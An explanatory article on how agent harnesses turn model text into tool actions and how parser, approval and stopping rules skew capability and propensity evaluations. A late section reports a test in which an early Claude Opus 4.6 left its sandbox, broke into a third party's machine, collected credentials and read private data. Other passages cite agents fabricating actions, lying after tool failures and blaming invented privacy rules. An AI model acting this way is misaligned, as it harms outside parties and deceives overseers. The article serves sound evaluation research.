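# How test harnesses turn AI model output into actions, and what that does to evaluation results

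## What stands between a model's text and an action?

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, which it handles as tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word. It can only output tokens, so it cannot open a file, send an email or check the weather. But companies sell systems built on these models that edit software, book flights and handle customers' complaints. These systems are usually called agents.

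Fairly ordinary software stands between a model's text and an action. It builds the model's input, finds requests for action in the output, and carries them out. Engineers call this software a harness, or a scaffold. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model plus a harness and caution that what the model contributes is only a proposal, and "a proposal is not an executed action". Anyone who tests an agent is therefore testing both the model and the harness, and a surprising result can come from either.

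(The word has a second use. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the agent harness, which lets a model act, from the evaluation harness, which hands out tasks, records the runs and grades them. "Harness" alone usually means the first.)

### One request, from prompt to deleted file

Suppose a user types "delete the old log file" into a coding agent, and the folder contains two log files, `app.log` and `app-2024.log`.

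The harness first builds the model's input, and the user's message is a small part of it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what the input contains for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: general instructions, a list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, a note giving the current folder, and last the user's message. Each entry in the tool list has a name, a description in English and the arguments the tool takes. Codex's shell tool, which runs commands on the computer, takes a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit.

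A server then turns the input into tokens, the model produces new ones, and the server turns those back into text. The text may be a message for the user. It may also contain a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to run a named function with given arguments. Here, a sensible first call would name the shell tool and give the command `ls`, which lists the files in a folder.

The parser comes next. It is the part of the harness or of the model's server that picks tool calls out of the raw text and accepts or rejects them. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists three things the parser can find: a final answer, a tool call or a malformed string. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives developers a format in which a well-formed call is a small block with the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier that lets the harness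 later match the result to the request.

The harness now runs the command in the environment, which is all the files, programs, networks, and people, real or simulated, that the model's actions can reach during the run. The operating system returns two file names. The harness adds the call and its result to the end of the input and sends the whole input to the model again, because the model keeps nothing from one request to the next unless the harness sends it again.

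On the second pass the model emits another call, with the command `rm app-2024.log`. The harness handles it the same way, and this time the command deletes a file. On the third pass the model writes "I've deleted the old log file" and makes no tool call, so the harness stops and returns control to the user. The harness can also stop for other reasons, such as a limit on length or on the number of steps. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page for developers, states the underlying rule: "The model never runs anything on its own."

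The transcript is the full record of such a run, including its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results. It may contain claims about actions that never happened. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but an evaluator needs to check whether the airline's database holds a reservation. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes 255 bugs, collected from user reports on four popular agent projects, that depended on both the model's output and the harness's handling of it. In one, a coding agent described starting a program, opening the browser's developer tools and watching the network traffic. The user had never granted access to those tools, and the harness had no record of any such calls. The researchers counted 20 fabrications of this kind, 18 of which produced no error or warning.

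A pass or fail mark also loses information about how an agent failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error gets the same score as one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the project's history.

### Where the same call does nothing

Even if the model emits the same call to delete `app-2024.log`, character for character, there are at least three places where the call can fail to delete the file.

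One component is the parser, which must recognise a tool call before the harness can run it. Models are trained to write tool calls in particular formats, and the server may not parse the format a model uses. The call may then pass through as ordinary text, and the run ends because the harness finds no tool call in the message. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, reports that 64 runs of one model ended because its reply contained no recognised call. In 60 of them, the reply was a tool call in a tag-based format that the model server did not parse. Another 202 calls from the same model went through, so it usually used the right format. Many of the lost calls broke off after the function name or a single argument, so a more tolerant parser might not have recovered them all.

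The harness also checks each call after parsing it and before running the tool. It can refuse a readable call because an argument is missing, because its rules forbid deletion, or because it asks a human for approval and the human declines. It also has nothing to run if the tool does not exist. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) compares how often two openly released models called fictional tools. One did so at least once in 33% of its task attempts, usually calling a tool named "unknown". The other did so in 2%, and the tools it invented included "boring" and "person in charge".

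The last thing between a model's text and an action is the environment. The tool may be a mocked tool, which returns a prepared or invented result and performs no real operation. The harness may then return "file deleted" to the model even though no file existed. The command may instead run in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where actions run for real but should have no effect outside. In that case the command deletes a file from a copy that the evaluator later discards. In a live environment, the same call deletes someone's real file. The model's input can be identical in all three cases.

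A sandbox may also cover only some of an agent's tools, which a casual reader of a test report could miss. Bolin notes that the one in Codex covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools that the user connects from other providers have to enforce their own limits.

Research on dangerous abilities often uses two kinds of test environment. A capture-the-flag task is a hacking exercise whose goal is to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". A cyber range is a larger environment, a simulated computer network built for attack exercises, where the agent may have to move from one machine to another before it reaches anything of value. Other environments simulate offices, shops or a customer in a chat.

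### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Evaluators run these tests for two purposes. Capability evaluations test what a model can do when it tries, with good tools and support, while propensity evaluations test what it tends to do when it has a choice. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon but refrains from doing so, which means it has the capability without the propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) and *Instrumental Choices* (2026) make the same distinction.

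Deleting log files can be used to test either capability or propensity. To test capability, an evaluator might check whether the agent can work out which of forty logs are out of date and remove only those. The evaluator should give it decent tools, informative error messages and several attempts. In a propensity test, the evaluator might ask the agent to free up disk space in a folder that also holds an audit log, with an instruction elsewhere to keep that log. Deleting the audit log is easy, so the evaluator measures how often the agent does it despite the instruction.

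Many safety tests describe a situation in a paragraph and have the model pick an answer, which is easier than building a working agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that such answers are a poor guide to what an agent built on the same model will do. A questionnaire gives the model the relevant facts and two or three options, whereas an agent has to piece the facts together from emails, chat messages and files, and can do anything its tools allow. The two authors concede that it is still an open empirical question how far answers and behaviour diverge. But if they are even roughly right, a serious propensity test needs a working agent, and any fault in the harness can then affect its results.

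Those faults have different effects in the two kinds of test. In a capability evaluation, they typically cause the test to miss an ability the model has. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave models 280 chemistry questions that required looking up the properties of molecules. For gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, 359 runs ended with a tool call returned as plain text, because the server's parser failed when the model asked for several lookups at once. When every tool gave correct results, scoring only the final answers would have given the model 52%. It scored 97% on the runs that the server handled properly. That figure probably overstates the model's ability somewhat, since questions needing several lookups are likely to be harder and are also the most exposed to the fault. Even so, the server caused most of the apparent weakness.

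Anthropic reports a similar jump on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. The score of its model Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 42% to 95% after staff fixed errors in the grading and the tasks and switched to a less restrictive harness. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the gain came from the harness.

Capability scores can also be too high. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that found the answers to capture-the-flag tasks in online blogs. Evaluators can correct errors in either direction by repairing the setup, reading the transcripts and running the test again. A handful of clean successes is enough to support the claim that a model can do a task, however many earlier runs were broken.

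A propensity is a rate, and a fault in the harness can raise or lower the measured figure without leaving an obvious sign. In the audit log example, the model emits a call to delete the log, but the parser misses the call. The log survives, so an evaluator who inspects only the folder records good behaviour and misses the model's inclination to delete it. If the 60 unparsed calls in *AGIBenchmark* had been forbidden actions, the same method would have counted them as 60 instances of restraint.

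A tool fault can also make a model appear inclined to lie. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,024 test items in which a tool always fails to supply the value the user wants, such as a bank balance. The main model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. When the tool reported an error, the model gave no dishonest answers under a typical business prompt. When the tool reported success but the value was missing or unusable, between 3.5% and 45.3% of answers were dishonest, depending on what was wrong with the value. Some of these answers are less serious than outright lying, because the paper also counts repeating a garbled value as though it were the answer. Still, an evaluator whose tool broke silently could find a much higher rate of lying than if the tool had returned an error message.

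Broken tools can also make a model look better than it is, because the model may blame the failure on an invented restriction, such as a privacy rule, which looks like caution in the results. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, tested for this by giving four models empty or damaged tool results. With a neutral prompt, one of 396 runs produced such a reply, and it blamed the limits of the functions the model had been given, not privacy. After Singh added a standard line about protecting privacy, 15 of 380 runs did, most of them involving medical records. These numbers are small and come from models of the GPT-4o and Llama 3 generation, so I wouldn't apply the rates to current models.

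An evaluator has to settle two questions before a result of either kind means much. The first is which outputs count as actions. No real file was lost when the parser dropped the deletion, when a human vetoed it or when it went to a mocked tool, but it isn't obvious that an evaluator should score these cases alike. The second is how the environment affects the conclusion, and in particular whether a deletion in a throwaway copy is evidence of what the same model would do to a file that somebody needs.

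## How does a harness decide which text becomes an action?

Before anyone can judge whether a deletion should count as an action, the harness has to determine whether the model's text contains a request it can run. This depends on how the model writes its calls and how the software around it reads them.

### How the tools get into the prompt

A developer describes each tool to the server in a structured form. For the shell tool in the log-file example, the description might look like this:

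```json
{
  "name": "shell",
  "description": "Run a command on the computer",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "command": {"type": "string"},
      "timeout": {"type": "integer"}
    },
    "required": ["command"]
  }
}
```

The notation is JSON, a common way of writing structured data as text. Everything under `parameters` is a schema, a set of rules for the arguments. This one requires a text command and accepts an optional time limit, which must be a whole number.

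Before each request, a small program called a chat template joins these descriptions and the rest of the model's input into one text. It adds markers that show where each message begins and whether the user, the model or a tool produced it. The model then continues that text.

The developer also controls whether the model can or must call tools. *Tool Calling*, part of the documentation for vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, lists the settings. Under `auto`, the model may call a tool but doesn't have to. Under `required`, it must make at least one call, and the developer can also force a call to a specific tool. Under `none`, the model can only write text, but vLLM still includes the tool descriptions in the prompt unless the developer turns that off too.

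The `required` setting could invalidate a propensity test because it forces the model to call a tool, so the model can't decline in words. If every available tool does harm, the model has no way to decline.

### How the model marks a call

Model families write tool calls in different formats. Meta's Llama 3.1 models write a JSON object with the tool's name and arguments. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 puts similar JSON between a pair of tags. Llama 4 models can write a Python list, such as `[shell(command='rm app-2024.log')]`, and Olmo 3 puts Python-style calls on separate lines between a pair of tags. NVIDIA's documentation for its serving software lists another format for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which write different kinds of output into different labelled channels.

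Tool calls are easier to parse when special tokens mark where they start and end. A model's vocabulary can include tokens reserved for this purpose, which rarely appear in ordinary text. Llama 3.2 has no such tokens, so vLLM's parser for Python-style calls can't handle a message that contains both text and a call. If a model writes "I'll delete the old log now" before a correctly written call, the parser may miss the call.

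A more lenient parser has the opposite weakness. vLLM's parser for Salesforce's xLAM models looks for calls in several places, including JSON inside code blocks. This catches calls in unusual formats, but it could also turn an example that the model was only showing to the user into a real call.

Whoever starts the server chooses the parser, and vLLM offers more than twenty. If they choose the wrong one, calls can stay in the reply as plain text, as happened to the 60 lost calls in *AGIBenchmark*.

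The server can also prevent malformed calls while the model is writing them. A model writes one token at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picking one. With constrained decoding, before each pick the server rules out any token that would break the schema, so the arguments of the finished call have to fit it. vLLM does this whenever the developer forces a call. Under `auto`, it does so only if the developer has marked at least one tool as strict, and otherwise it extracts calls from whatever the model wrote. In vLLM's words, the developer gets "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one", so the call could still delete the wrong log.

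### Five versions of one deletion

Suppose a model can write anything and "intends" to delete `app-2024.log`. Here are five outputs it might produce and how a harness usually responds to each.

| Output | Example | What a typical harness does |
|---|---|---|
| Valid call | `{"name": "shell", "arguments": {"command": "rm app-2024.log"}}` | Runs the command and returns the result |
| Broken JSON | `{"name": "shell", "arguments": {"command": "rm app-` | Returns a parsing error, or treats the message as plain text |
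| Wrong arguments | `{"name": "shell", "arguments": {"cmd": "rm app-2024.log"}}` | Returns an error, because the schema requires `command` |
| Unknown tool | `{"name": "delete_file", "arguments": {"path": "app-2024.log"}}` | Returns an error, because it has no such function |
| Ordinary prose | I'll delete app-2024.log now. | Ends the run, or asks the model to continue |

Only the valid call deletes anything, but how the harness responds to the others affects the rest of the run. If it returns an error, the model can correct itself. If it treats broken JSON as a final answer, the run ends, and the transcript may show only an oddly formatted reply.

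Pharia Skill, a toolkit for building agents, passes tool errors back to the model so that it can try again. According to a comment in its source code, the model may have misspelled the name of the tool or its arguments.

Prose is a harder case because a modern model message has several parts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a message with up to three fields: hidden reasoning, commentary and a tool call. A model can announce the deletion in its commentary and leave the tool-call field empty. In the same set-up, the harness omits earlier reasoning from what it sends back at each step, so the model may receive a call it made three steps ago without the reasoning behind it.

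### One set of weights, several hosts

Kimi K2 is a good test of how much this matters. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so any hosting company can run it on its own servers. Performance "is inconsistent across API vendors", according to Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), even though the vendors in principle all offer the same thing. The company built a public test to show where performance differs.

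The test sends the same prompts to each host. According to EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit with its own version of the test, the software then compares each reply with the one from Moonshot's service. It checks whether the host's model called a tool for the same prompts and whether the calls fit the schema.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's run of this test on vLLM. On about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 tool calls, all valid, while the same model on vLLM produced 218 valid calls. The engineer traced the gap to three faults, none of them in the model's weights.

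The largest fault was in the prompt. Moonshot's chat template added the marker that opens the model's turn only when a particular option was set. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only the options that the template's code declared by name, which didn't include this one. The prompt therefore ended right after the user's message, and the model often continued with plain text when it should have replied with a tool call.

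The next fault occurred when an earlier tool call in the conversation had no accompanying text. vLLM represented the empty text as a list, and Moonshot's template printed that list, including its brackets, in the prompt before the call. This disrupted the model's output.

The last fault was in the parser. Kimi K2 gives each call an identifier, which should look like `functions.search:2`. Sometimes the model wrote `search:2`, usually because the conversation already contained identifiers in another style. vLLM's parser split the identifier at the full stop to find the tool's name. When there was no full stop, the parser raised an error and discarded the call, even though the tool's name and arguments were readable. Moonshot's own service avoids the problem by rewriting old identifiers before passing them to the model.

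After the Kimi team corrected the template, vLLM produced about 1,000 valid calls (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). Roughly 320 more failed validation. In some of these, the model called a tool, such as an image generator, that appeared in the conversation history but wasn't available in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents such calls with a constrained decoding component it calls the "Enforcer".

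The Enforcer can hide a model's propensities from an evaluator. The model tended to call tools it hadn't been given when it ran on vLLM, but this tendency didn't show on Moonshot's service because the server blocked the tokens needed to make such calls. That is clearly better for customers. An evaluator who wants to know what the weights tend to produce would get a more accurate measurement from vLLM, provided that the host's prompts were correct.

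Services running the same model can also differ in how many valid calls they produce. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports results for a later model, Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. Moonshot's two services produced 1,958 and 1,984 calls, and the host Fireworks produced 1,703. All the calls were valid, so a check of the schema alone would have given all three services a perfect score. Some of the gap could be chance, because the test samples the model's output with some randomness. But Fireworks produced about 250 fewer calls than Moonshot's services, which differed from each other by only 26.

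Finding the source of a fault usually means reading the raw output. NVIDIA sorts failed calls this way in *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2*. If the reply contains raw call syntax that the server should have converted, the parser is probably at fault. If the server returned a usable reply but the model didn't do what the task required, NVIDIA attributes the failure to the model or the engine that runs it. A third group stays unassigned until someone has looked at the details. That seems wise because the Kimi faults interacted, and two of them were mistakes in the prompt that made the model itself write worse calls.

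### What a rejected call costs

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* notes that tool errors "compound in agents", and a little arithmetic shows how quickly.

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on tasks such as handling email, calendars and customer records, with the same harness, prompts and retry rules for every model. Overall, 3.3% of tool calls failed schema validation. The six lowest failure rates ranged from 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 2.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, so some of the other eight models must have had rates well above 3.3%.

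If a harness ended a run at the first rejected call (Claw-Eval's doesn't), nearly two thirds of 30-call runs would fail because of formatting alone, assuming each call had a 96.7% chance of passing. The chance that all 30 calls pass is 0.967 to the power of 30, or about 37%.

If the model gets one retry per call, a call is lost only when both tries fail. Assuming the two tries are independent, this happens with probability 0.033 × 0.033, or about 0.1%. Over 30 calls, about 97% of runs lose no calls.

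This result depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. If a model repeats its mistake half the time, each call has a 1.65% chance of failing twice and only about 61% of runs survive. Small differences between models also grow over a run. With no retries, 72% of runs would survive a 1.1% rejection rate but only 53% would survive a 2.1% rate, so a leaderboard based on such a harness would show a 19-point gap between two models that differ by one bad call in a hundred.

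Whether a model's retry improves on its first attempt depends largely on the error message. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* proposes a change to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It gives the example of a flight-booking tool that accepts only future dates in day/month/year format. The tool's error message includes today's date, which a model with an outdated idea of the year needs to correct its request. Under the protocol's rules at the time, however, the software around the model could catch such an error and never pass it on, so the model would retry without knowing what was wrong.

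Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), divides errors by whether the model could do something about them. According to UK AISI's *Custom Tools*, the model by default receives errors such as command timeouts, denied file permissions and outputs that are too long. An unexpected fault, such as a lost connection to the sandbox, stops the run and marks it as an error. This division is sensible because it keeps the evaluator's infrastructure failures out of the model's score. Developers can override the defaults for any tool, so two evaluations in Inspect may treat the same timeout differently.

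A harness can also retry a command without new output from the model. When a sandbox command times out, Inspect may run it up to two more times. This is harmless if the command only lists files, but if it adds a line to a file or sends a message, one tool call could have its effect three times. UK AISI therefore lets developers turn these retries off.

Ye and colleagues also tested how well models recover from external faults by making random calls to the mocked services return an error message or stall for a few seconds. With 60% of calls affected, the highest rate tested, Claude Opus 4.6 still solved about 77% of the general tasks in at least one of three attempts, compared with 81% without faults. The share it solved in all three attempts fell further, from 71% to 57%, which suggests that a model that can see errors and retry usually still completes the task, but less reliably.

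### Approval

A harness can also hold a valid call for approval. In Inspect, the approver may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. UK AISI's *Tool Approval* lists five possible decisions: approve the call, change its arguments, reject it, pass it to the next approver or end the run. A typical policy sends shell commands to a human and approves all other calls automatically.

The order of the steps affects what an evaluator can learn from the records. Inspect checks a call's arguments against the schema before any approver sees it. If a model tries to delete the audit log but leaves out a required argument, the call fails the schema check and never reaches an approver. Someone who counted approver rejections to measure how often the model attempts forbidden deletions would miss this attempt.

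Approval records can also mislead in the other direction. Some agents, such as Codex, come with their own harness, and Inspect can review their calls only as they pass from the model to the agent. If Inspect rejects one call in a message, it discards the whole message and has the model write a new one. After three rejected messages in a row, it ends the run. If a message contains a harmless call followed by a forbidden one, the log will show an approval for the harmless call, although it never ran. UK AISI warns that approval here records "that the call was permitted, not that it was executed".

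Tool calls made by a script can also escape review. In one mode of Codex, the model writes a script and makes a single call to run it. The approver sees that call, but if the developer has allowed the script to use tools outside the sandbox, no approval policy applies to the script's calls to those tools.

### How a run ends

The simplest stopping rule, which ended the log-file run, is to stop at the first message without a tool call. UK AISI documents a basic loop in Inspect that works this way. Models sometimes output a message that announces a tool call but doesn't include one, and the loop stops as if the model had finished.

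Inspect's standard agent has a tool for submitting an answer. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* explains that if the model writes a message without calling a tool, the harness by default sends a reply that begins "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". The reply also reminds the model that it can submit if the task seems complete.

This is clearly better for a capability evaluation, because a forgotten call no longer makes the model fail the task. It is more of a problem for a propensity evaluation. Suppose the model is asked to free up disk space and writes, "I'd rather not delete the audit log without checking with you first." The harness can't distinguish a refusal from an oversight, so it sends the same request to proceed. The model receives this as a message from the user and could easily interpret it as permission. If the model then deletes the log, the evaluator has measured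 how it behaves after being prompted to continue.

Another option in the same agent retries refusals by resending the request when a provider's content filter blocks the reply. UK AISI's example allows three retries. If the filter blocked half of all attempts at random, about 94% of requests would get through within four tries. The option is therefore useful for measuring what the model can do without the filter, but not for measuring how often the product refuses.

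Most of the remaining runs end when they reach a limit. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* covers limits on time, messages, turns, tokens and cost. A turn is one reply from the model, and a token limit by default counts all input and output tokens. A run that reaches a limit still gets a score, nearly always "incorrect".

These limits can allow fewer calls than they seem to. With a limit of 30 messages, which UK AISI uses as an example, the system instructions and the task take up two. If the model makes one call per turn, each call uses two more, one for the call and one for the result, so the model gets 14 calls. Rejected calls and their error messages also count toward the limit, so a model that often makes invalid calls runs out sooner, even if the harness lets it retry after every mistake.

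Long runs also have to fit into the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. By default, Inspect's standard agent stops when the window is full, but the evaluator can have the harness drop or summarise older material instead. When the harness summarises, the log keeps the full history but the model receives only the shortened version. A reader of the log may then wonder why the model ignored an instruction, when the summary had left that instruction out.

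Even the software version can affect how a run ends. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) for a release at the end of October lists a fix for agents that bring their own harness. When such an agent reaches its own limit, Inspect now ends only that agent, not the whole run. Two evaluators with identical tasks and settings could therefore have seen their runs end differently if one ran them in September and the other in November.

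### A run that would not stop

All of these rules let the harness decide when to stop. The model may also need a way to stop, particularly when the task has become impossible. In January 2026, Anthropic tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on a capture-the-flag task, one of several tests that year in which models reached real systems. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a fault in the environment had left the connection open.

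During the exercise, the model gave its target machine a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which made both the target and the flag unreachable. According to Anthropic's account, published in September, the model recognised this and used a command to abort the task. The command didn't work because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times over the rest of the run.

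Between those attempts, the model first looked for permitted ways to reach the target and found none. Then it explored its surroundings, got out to the internet and entered a third party's machine. There it found a password that gave it administrator access, collected more credentials, changed the system's settings and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget.

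The broken command doesn't fully excuse the model's behavior, because a model with no way to quit can still do nothing, or spend its remaining tokens explaining that the task is impossible. This model raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated party in only 1% of its reasoning passages, and it didn't question whether it had permission in any of them. Anthropic is still less worried about this incident than about the others it examined, largely because the model tried to abort.

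There is some evidence of what a working exit would have changed, though from a different model. In another of the incidents, an internal research model also lost its target and went on to attack outside systems. Anthropic replayed that run with one added instruction, which let the model end the task without penalty, using a command and a valid justification, if a failure in the environment had made the task impossible. When Anthropic restarted the run from the point where the model found its target gone, the model took the exit within four turns every time. When Anthropic restarted it from a later point, where the model was already reasoning about whether the internet it was using was real, the model quit within ten turns in only 40% of replays.

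The promise of no penalty may have made quitting more attractive than usual. Even so, in the Opus 4.6 run, the model first tried to abort before it had touched anyone else's machine, and a harness that acted on the command would have ended the run at that point.

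## How much of a capability score belongs to the harness?

A coding agent can fail a task because the model picked the wrong file, the server missed a tool call, or rejected calls used up the turn limit. The benchmark records a zero in each case, and the score is usually published under only the model's name. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) looked for earlier tests of a dozen model versions on nine agent benchmarks. Only two of the benchmarks had tests of four or more of those models in the same harness. On the other seven, a gap between two models' scores could have come from the models or the harnesses.

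A team at Princeton University runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to try to fix this. The published results cover 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000. On some benchmarks, the team ran the same models in two harnesses, one written for that benchmark and a "generalist" one that stays the same across benchmarks. Comparing the two shows how much a score changes when only the harness is different.

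### Splitting a score

If an evaluator runs every model in every harness, the score B(M,H) of model M in harness H is the sum of four numbers: the average of all the scores, the model's average minus that overall average, the harness's average minus the overall average, and a remainder that statisticians call the interaction. The interaction is positive when the model scores higher in that harness than the sum of the first three numbers.

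Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, splits in the same way. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who want every agent score to come with a description of its harness, build their method on this equation:

```
variance of B(M,H) = model variance + harness variance + interaction variance
```

Four scores from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* page show how a harness can affect a capability score. The benchmark has 50 tasks, and in each one the agent has to fix a problem reported in an open-source Python project. SWE-Agent is a harness written for this kind of work.

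| | SWE-Agent | Generalist | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68 | 34 | 51 |
| GPT-5 Medium | 46 | 12 | 29 |
| Harness's average | 57 | 23 | 40 |

The two models' averages are 11 points above and below the overall average of 40, so the model variance is 11 squared, or 121. The harnesses' averages are 17 points above and below it, which gives a variance of 289. The interaction is the difference between each real score and the sum of the overall average, the model effect and the harness effect. For Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-Agent, that sum is 40 + 11 + 17 = 68, which equals its real score. The other three sums also match exactly, so the interaction variance is 0. The harness accounts for 289 of the total variance of 410, or about 70%.

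These models are from 2025, and four cells are weak evidence. By September 2026, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the three best models scored between 96% and 97% on the full benchmark, all using a simple harness called Mini-SWE-agent. A different harness could add at most 4 points to those scores, far less than 34.

The zero is also a coincidence. Each cell comes from a single run, and one task is worth two points. When the leaderboard team ran Claude Opus 4.1 twice in SWE-Agent without changing anything, it scored 54% and 68%, a gap of 14 points. To account for such variation between repeated runs, *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, adds a fourth component. This component can't be estimated from one run per cell, so the noise ends up in the other three. A drop of 34 points in both models is much harder to attribute to chance.

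The split also depends on which models go into the grid. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a weaker model that scored 24% and 2%, changes the model variance to 361, the harness variance to 196 and the interaction to 9. The harnesses are the same, but the model now accounts for the larger part of the variance because the two models' scores are further apart. A finding that the harness matters more than the model therefore depends partly on which models and harnesses were compared.

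The interaction between model and harness can also account for most of the variance in scores. CORE-Bench, the test of reproducing published research, has its own harness, CORE-Agent. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)* page lists that model at 37.8% in CORE-Agent and 62.2% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The leaderboard's *Claude Code* page lists Claude Opus 4.1 at 42.2%, down from 51.1% in CORE-Agent. The variances are about 3 for the model, 15 for the harness and 69 for the interaction. Which model scores higher depends on the harness, since Sonnet 4.5 is 13 points worse than Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent and 20 points better in Claude Code.

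Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95%, but Anthropic didn't say how much of the rise came from the new harness, Claude Code. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's front page lists the model at 77.8% in Claude Code with automatic grading and 95.5% after staff graded the answers by hand. Roughly two thirds of the rise therefore came with the new harness and one third with the regrading.

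The generalist harness can outperform a specialized one. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web research and reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 scored 74.5% in the generalist harness and 30.9% in a harness designed for research.

Some of these gaps have mundane causes. In AssistantBench, another web benchmark, the agent is supposed to return a blank answer if it can't find the information. The instructions in the harness that Kapoor and colleagues used were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful in a separate field. Models sometimes followed the harness's instructions, explained why they were abstaining, and had the explanation graded as a wrong answer. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, OpenAI's o3 scored 46% in one harness and 0% in the other, and the 0% run cost about $100 more. The 0% score looks more like the result of a faulty connection between model and harness, similar to the one that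 affected Kimi K2 on vLLM, than a measurement of o3's programming ability.

### Does the harness usually matter more?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues think capability scores often depend on the harness, at least on long tasks and among models of similar strength. Their theoretical argument starts from the fact that the model receives only the input the harness gives it. If a tool fails, the model can't correct course until the harness reports the failure. They say a better model makes fewer mistakes, but the harness determines what happens after a mistake, so recovery doesn't improve with the model. The claim about recovery seems too strong, because two models can make very different use of the same error message.

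The experiment used GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per cell. The minimal harness had neither retries nor shortening of old material, and the improved one had both. The full harness also checked the model's work at every step and could return to an earlier state if something went wrong.

| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
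| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The paper's main result is that harness variance averages 7.8 times model variance, but both averages include the interaction between model and harness. Splitting the grid into three parts, as above, gives about 0.6 for the model, 16.7 for the harness and 1.8 for the interaction, which makes the harness look even more important. A different model also ranks first under each harness.

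But much of this follows from the design. The researchers chose three models that scored close together on a coding leaderboard and harnesses that ran from bare to elaborate, which made small model variance and large harness variance likely. The gaps between models within a harness, 2.5 to 5 points, are also about what chance could produce with 100 tasks and two runs, so the changes in ranking may not be real. The researchers don't claim that the ratio is universal, and they say they would be refuted if the model variance exceeded the harness variance in a similar grid with models of comparable strength. But "comparable" is hard to define. If it means "close on a leaderboard", then the model variance is small almost by definition. The researchers acknowledge that their definition is informal and that leaderboard positions already depend on the harness.

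Evidence from other people's harnesses is therefore more useful. According to figures that Zhang, Xu and colleagues collected, the six leading models on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, scored within 4.9 points of each other in a shared harness. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that harness to Claude Code.

Many harnesses compete on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a command line. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) lists scores for two 2026 models in two of these harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% in Terminus-2 and 74.7% in Terminus-Kira, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.5% and 74.8%. The harness accounts for about five-sixths of the variance among these four scores, and the rest is split about evenly between the model and the interaction of model and harness. Terminus-Kira's developers had tuned it for Opus 4.6, which may be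 why Opus gained almost twice as much as Gemini from the switch.

*How good is your harness?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, statistically separates the effects of harness and model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores. It finds that choosing the best harness raises scores about as much as choosing the best model, and that some harnesses suit some models better than others. Guo and colleagues examined the same leaderboard and found gaps between harnesses well above the reported standard errors. Official entries run each task five times and may not change the time or memory limits, so extra computing resources don't explain those gaps. Still, Guo and colleagues reject the idea that the harness alone explains the results, because the tasks require planning, coding and debugging that the model has to supply.

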